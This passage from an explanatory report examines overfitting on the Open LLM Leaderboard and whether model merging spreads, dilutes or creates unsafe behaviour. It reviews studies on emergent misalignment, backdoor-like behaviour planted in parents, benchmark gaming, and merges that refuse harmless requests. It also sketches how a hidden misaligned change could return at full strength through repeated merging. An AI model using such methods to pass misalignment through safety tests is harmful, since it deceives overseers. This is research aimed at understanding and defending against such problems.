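*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses this problem for machine-learning competitions in which participants submit many times and see a score each time. If the candidates are fixed in advance, the error in the best score grows in proportion to √(log k / n), the slow growth seen in the table for equal models. If participants can react to full scores, the error can grow as fast as √k. Blum and Hardt tried a practical attack on the scoring system of Kaggle, a competition website, and the scores quickly became less accurate as submissions increased.

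Their remedy, the Ladder, reveals less. It remembers the best score so far, R, and compares each new score s with it:

- If s > R + η, it publishes s, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, as the new best score.
- Otherwise it publishes R again.

Because scores lie between 0 and 1, R can rise by a step of η only about 1/η times. From most submissions, the participant therefore learns only that nothing has improved, and has little to adapt to. With a suitable η, the error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the participant chooses the next candidate. A step of one point would have hidden the late rise in the Yamshadow lineage from 76.29 to 76.86.

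The Ladder would still have been hard to use on the Open LLM Leaderboard. It works best when each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed to keep the error below ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts one participant holds. A community in which everyone can see and build on everyone else's scores is much like one participant with thousands of accounts. The benchmark answers were also public, so hobbyists could run the tests themselves and see their exact scores.

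These results describe the worst case, and ordinary competitors may overfit much less. When Blum and Hardt replayed the submissions from a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, they found little overfitting. Most public scores differed from the final ones by no more than chance would explain, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking. But that contest kept its answers secret, and its participants did not make new entries by combining each other's.

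### Gains tied to the format

Some improvements are real but help only on a particular kind of test. They can be large on GSM8K, where a program marks each answer by looking for the last number in it. In work by Zhang and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus scored 80.2% when marked by this program and 95.5% when people read its answers. The examples shown before each question can matter even more. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter maths model scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard examples and 76.0% with a different set that also phrased the final answer differently.

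A merge could therefore gain many points by picking up one parent's habit of ending answers with a bare number. The habit would also help on new problems marked by the same program, so the gain wouldn't be due to luck or memorisation. But someone reading the answers would notice no improvement in arithmetic. A person who selects merges by score alone can't distinguish this habit from better reasoning, and the habit may be easier to pass on, since the model needs it for every question.

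Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a model on conversations from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share of Arena conversations in the training data from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of conversation. Its performance on other tasks improved little.

### What new tests found

GSM1k, the set of new problems that Zhang and colleagues compared with GSM8K, is the most careful check on one of the leaderboard's tests. People wrote the problems without using language models, and other people solved them independently to confirm the answers. After checking, the researchers kept 1,205 of 2,108 problems, chosen so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. Readers shown one new problem among four old ones identified it 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In a timed test,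 people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain lower scores on GSM1k.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral-7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.1 | 36.4 | −2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |

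The strongest models of the time lost little or nothing. Mistral-7B, the ancestor of the leading 7B merges, lost 2.7 points, which could be chance (p = 0.08). With the other set of examples, Mistral-7B lost 1.1 points, and Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 2.3 instead of 6.2. Part of the gap therefore depends on how the questions are presented.

Leaked problems don't fully explain the losses either. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more, but the relationship was loose. The paper gives 0.36 as the correlation in one place and as its square in another, so this probability accounts for either 13% or 36% of the variation in rank. Math-Shepherd lost more than almost any other model, though it didn't assign the test text an especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chosen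 which version of a model to release by its benchmark score. Choosing a lucky version isn't enough to explain a loss of 7.2 points. On GSM8K, the median correlation within Yang and Chen's families was 0.44, so even the luckiest of 1,000 equally able related models at Math-Shepherd's level would gain only about 2.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tested lesser-known models from near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard and report that many did substantially worse on GSM1k. They conclude that these models were mainly gaming GSM8K. This would be the most direct evidence on community models, but the paper's results tables include no community merges, so readers can't tell whether merges lost more than fine-tunes.

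The leaderboard's change of benchmarks in June 2024 was a broader but less controlled test. According to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, some models moved up or down by as many as 59 places. A fall could mean that a model had adapted to the old questions. But the new benchmarks also tested different abilities and used different scoring rules, so a model could fall because it was weak at something the old tests had never measured. The published comparison doesn't separate merges from other models.

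No study has isolated the effect of merging on this kind of overstatement. A suitable test would pair merges with fine-tunes of the same base model that had equal scores on the old benchmarks, then give both groups new questions matched to the old ones as closely as GSM1k was to GSM8K. If the merges' scores fell more, the researchers would still have to exclude models with leaked answers in their ancestry and compare lineages in which people had tried similar numbers of candidates. That comparison would be difficult because few hobbyists recorded how many merges they discarded before uploading one.

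## Whether merging spreads or dilutes unsafe behaviour

The Open LLM Leaderboard never tested whether a model refuses harmful requests. TruthfulQA was its only measure of honesty, and the second version dropped it. Someone could merge a model that refuses to help plan a fraud with one that helps, get a high score, and never find out whether the merged model refuses.

Companies usually give the chat versions of their open models extra training to refuse harmful requests. Researchers call a model aligned if it behaves as intended in this respect, and misaligned if it gives harmful or malicious answers. The leaderboard's questions were almost all harmless, so a model's readiness to refuse probably had little direct effect on its score.

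A trait that doesn't affect selection can still change from one generation to the next. If only one parent model has the trait, averaging may dilute it. The trait may also spread along with a useful skill, as leaked test answers did. Or the parents may conflict, with one trained to refuse a request and the other trained to answer it, and the merged model can't do both. These outcomes are possible for unsafe behaviours as well as for refusals, so merging could make a model safer or less safe.

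Worries about merging combine three claims that need separate evidence. The inheritance claim is that a merged model can be unsafe because one of its parents was. The selection claim is that choosing parents by capability makes unsafe behaviour more common over generations. The creation claim is that merging can produce misaligned behaviour that no parent had.

### Merges with one unsafe parent

Early evidence that merging spreads unsafe behaviour comes from Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. They used several popular methods to merge expert models, not all of them well aligned, and found that the merged models inherited misalignment along with expertise.

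Their remedy applies to methods that use example data to choose each parent's weight in the merge. They generated two sets of synthetic examples, one for the experts' fields and one for safety, and used both in the choice. In simplified form, the method looks for the weights w that minimise

L_expert(w) + L_safety(w)

where each L is the merged model's error on one set. Refusing harmful requests becomes one of the skills that the search selects for, and the resulting merges did well on both safety and expertise. On the leaderboard, the equivalent would have been a seventh benchmark.

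The subtitle suggests that an unsafe parent outweighs the safe ones. A later experiment indicates that the outcome depends on how much each parent's training changed its weights. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned Google's small Gemma-3-1B-IT in two ways. One specialist learned to grade medical prompts by how harmful they are, on a scale from 0 to 3. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get around a model's safety training. The researchers then merged the two in equal parts:

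| Model | Harm graded correctly (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading specialist | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

Refusal survived every merge almost intact, while grading accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing. The two task vectors were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they didn't cancel. But the refusal specialist had trained on about 29 times as many examples, and its weight changes were four to five times as large in each layer. Averaging preserves that ratio. TIES favours the larger changes further, and it chose the refusal specialist's sign at 73.5% of the positions where the signs conflicted.

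The two skills, which Choudhary and colleagues describe as complementary, also conflict in practice, because a model that receives a harmful prompt can either grade it or refuse it. This looks like the problem Gilestro found in parents with contradictory conventions, whose conflict was also hard to detect from their weights. The grading specialist's refusal rate was 0.8% because it had learned to reply with a grade, so the low figure doesn't mean it helped attackers. The experiment therefore shows refusals surviving a merge with a parent that lacks them, which may be easier than surviving one with a parent trained to comply.

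When the researchers retrained the refusal specialist on only 9,000 examples, it refused 77.0% of jailbreaks by itself, and its linear average with the grading specialist refused 58.8%. The DARE-TIES merge now favoured grading and refused only 29.2%. Merging the same two parents can thus produce a fairly safe or a fairly unsafe model, depending on the operator.

A merge can also inherit too much caution. The four merges in the table refused between 19% and 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the original Gemma. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes plain merges that refused to discuss basic medical triage or how to speed up a program, and others that leaked technical hints in response to harmful prompts.

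### Merging models trained on bad advice

Another kind of misalignment, called emergent misalignment, occurs when a model trained on bad advice in one field starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) tested whether this broad misalignment survives a merge, using published LoRA adapters trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. They merged the medical adapter with the financial one and, separately, with a benign one, varying the partner's share λ. They scaled each partner to the same size as the original adapter. The table shows how much broad misalignment remained. For two misaligned parents, 100% means the weighted average of their rates.

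| Model and partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |

Merging two misaligned models preserves nearly all of their shared behaviour, even though one learned it from medical advice and the other from financial advice. This matches the earlier finding that merging keeps shortcuts both parents have learned and tends to remove those only one has learned. When a misaligned model is merged with a benign one, the behaviour fades much faster than the misaligned model's share of the weights. An equal merge keeps half of the harmful weight change but almost none of the broad misalignment.

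Merging with an unsafe model therefore doesn't always make the result unsafe. But Zhou and Rodolà made the partners' changes equal in size, and hobbyists merging downloaded models rarely check this. A misaligned fine-tune with much larger changes than its partner might dominate the merge, as the refusal specialist did. The study also covers only LoRA adapters and single merges.

Merging in a benign adapter reduced broad misalignment more than it reduced narrow harmful behaviour. When the benign adapter made up 40% of the Qwen merge, 10% of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37% of the bad medical advice. Across four misaligned adapters and seven proportions, a significantly larger share of the narrow behaviour remained in 22 of 28 cases, and a significantly smaller share in none. A developer who tests such a merge only on general questions could conclude that it is safe when it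 still gives dangerous medical advice.

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which behaviour deliberately planted in a parent model also survived some merges.

There is thus good evidence that merges can inherit unsafe behaviour, but how often community merges did so is unknown. Hitit and colleagues randomly merged Hugging Face fine-tunes, several of which had had their refusals removed. This came close to a suitable test, but the results don't show whether the merged models still refused harmful requests.

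### Restoring refusals with a safer relative

Fine-tuning on harmless specialist data often weakens a model's refusals. Merging can reverse some of this. The simplest method, in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025), merges the fine-tune with the model it started from:

θ = (1 − α)θ_before + αθ_after = θ_before + α(θ_after − θ_before)

The right-hand side shows that the merge only scales down what fine-tuning changed, including both the new skill and the damage to refusals. The method therefore helps if the scaled-down change keeps the skill but removes most of the damage. The paper reports that merging reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the new task, across several models and tasks. The method needs no safety data, which helps because companies seldom publish their alignment data.

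Thakkar et al. (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs*, merge a specialist model's changes with those of an aligned model. For medical and financial versions of Llama 3, they report large gains in alignment with little or no loss of specialist skill. Other methods change less of the model. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers with a safety-aligned model, though according to the paper, the result may keep unsafe behaviour from either parent. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes transferring only the base model's refusal direction, a pattern in its internal activity associated with refusing, into the fine-tuned model's weights.

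These repairs are compatible with Hammoud and colleagues' result, because averaging moves a model towards its partner whether the partner is safer or less safe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) shows safety declining when chat models are merged back towards their own base models. The merged models' safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell towards the base models' level, roughly 43% to 60%. But scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely moved, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

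To restore refusals this way, someone has to deliberately choose a safer model to merge with and then measure the result. The leaderboard rewarded neither step. If merging with a safer related model lowered the GSM8K score by half a point, the result would have ranked below a less safe version without that loss.

### Does selection for capability make models less safe?

That example doesn't establish the selection claim, because sometimes the safer sibling will have the higher score. The Price equation, a standard identity in evolutionary biology, separates the effect of selection from the effect of inheritance. Let z be a model's refusal rate and w its contribution to the next generation, counting half an offspring for each parent of a two-parent merge. The average refusal rate then changes by

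Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

where Δz is the difference between an offspring and its parent. The first term measures whether models that refuse more, or less, are used more often as parents. The second measures whether offspring differ from the parents they came from.

Suppose half the models in a population refuse 90% of harmful requests and the other half refuse 20%, for an average of 55%. If the less cautious half supplies 60% of the parents, selection lowers the average among parents by seven points, to 48%. If both halves supply equally many parents, selection has no effect on the average. Refusals could still become rarer if merging cautious models with incautious ones tended to produce incautious models, but selection by score wouldn't be the cause.

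The selection claim depends on whether high-scoring models refuse less than low-scoring ones. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that selection favours variants that gain fitness at the expense of safety, and that refusals are easily lost because alignment training changes a model only superficially. This is plausible for lineages that people keep fine-tuning for higher scores, since each round may remove some refusals. But the argument concerns AI agents that modify themselves, and the paper has no data on merged populations. High-scoring models could also refuse more than low-scoring ones. Companies' chat models often have both high scores and extensive safety training, and choosing them as parents would make refusals more common.

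Counts of unsafe models on Hugging Face don't show whether merging spreads or dilutes unsafe behaviour either. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models, meaning models without adequate safeguards, among the 17,104 they examined. Some were merges, but the definition also includes base models that never had safety training, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1. They also classified models partly by ancestry, assuming that descendants of an uncensored model are probably uncensored too, which makes the counts poorly suited to measuring inheritance. The classification itself seems accurate, since they tested a random sample of 84 models and all were uncensored.

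Many of these models are also uncensored because their makers wanted them to be. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traces the deliberate removal of safeguards from open models and finds 1,643 applications on GitHub that use the results, a quarter of them explicitly malicious. These people are selecting directly for the absence of refusals, whereas the selection claim is that unsafe behaviour arises as an unintended side effect of selecting for something else.

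A direct test would follow refusals through an evolving population. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) offers a usable criterion for repeated training, which counts safety as degraded if, for some margin δ above zero,

average refusal in generation T < average refusal at the start − δ

Even if a merging population met this criterion, selection might not be the cause, because averaging alone could lower refusals. The experiment would also need a second population with randomly chosen parents and a third that selects among fine-tunes without merging. All three would start from the same models, and the refusal test would not be used to choose parents. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) similarly recommends assessing safety separately from capability over successive updates. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison, so the claim about selection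 remains a hypothesis.

### Can safe parents have an unsafe offspring?

Several papers write as if it were established that merging individually safe models can produce unsafe behaviour that no parent model showed. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, for example, cites earlier work as showing this. Hammoud and colleagues' result can't support the claim, because some of the models they merged were already misaligned.

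Li and colleagues also write that a merge may answer harmful requests that either parent would reject. Their own baseline gives little sign of this. They merged pairs of ordinary, unmodified models and counted harmful answers to 520 prompts:

| Base family | First parent (%) | Second parent (%) | Merge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral | 25.0 | 21.9 | 24.0 |

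Only the Llama 3 merge gave more harmful answers than either parent, about 16 compared with 5 and 10, and this difference is small enough to be due to chance. Li and colleagues obtained very unsafe merges from parents they had deliberately altered to look acceptable on their own. Merging can therefore create unsafe behaviour in principle, but their result provides little evidence of how often this happens by accident.

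Zhou and Rodolà tested whether merging could strengthen a useful ability that was weak in both parents. They used activation oracles, models trained to read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. The task was to recover a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal. Neither parent succeeded more than 9.5% of the time, while a model trained jointly on both parents' tasks succeeded 23.7% of the time. The best of many merges reached only 12.6%. Between 63% and 70% of the joint model's change, measured by its squared size, could not be reproduced by reweighting the parents.

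This suggests that merging is a poor way to create strong new behaviour, whether good or bad. The evidence is indirect because the ability had nothing to do with misalignment. Changes that are harmless separately can also interact in a network, a problem called epistasis.

A merged model could be more dangerous than either parent without having any new goals or habits. Suppose one parent has extensive knowledge of computer security but refuses to help with attacks, while the other answers any request but has little of that knowledge. The merged model might combine the first parent's knowledge with the second's compliance. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* argues that merging a chat model with its base adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base. That argument doesn't extend to this case, where the knowledge and the compliance come from different fine-tunes.

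Unsafe behaviour could also seem to come from nowhere when it was really inherited. Let A be the change that makes a model broadly misaligned, and let B and C be two benign changes. An equal merge of A with B, and another of A with C, might both pass a test for broad misalignment, as Zhou and Rodolà's equal merges nearly would. If someone then adds their task vectors at full size, the result is

(½A + ½B) + (½A + ½C) = A + ½B + ½C

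and A is back at full strength. Nobody appears to have tested whether the misalignment returns with it, and the benign changes might still suppress it. The recipe isn't far-fetched, though, since the weights in Sakana AI's best merge added up to almost 2. Testing the parents' behaviour wouldn't reveal the risk. Their ancestry would, if someone had recorded it.
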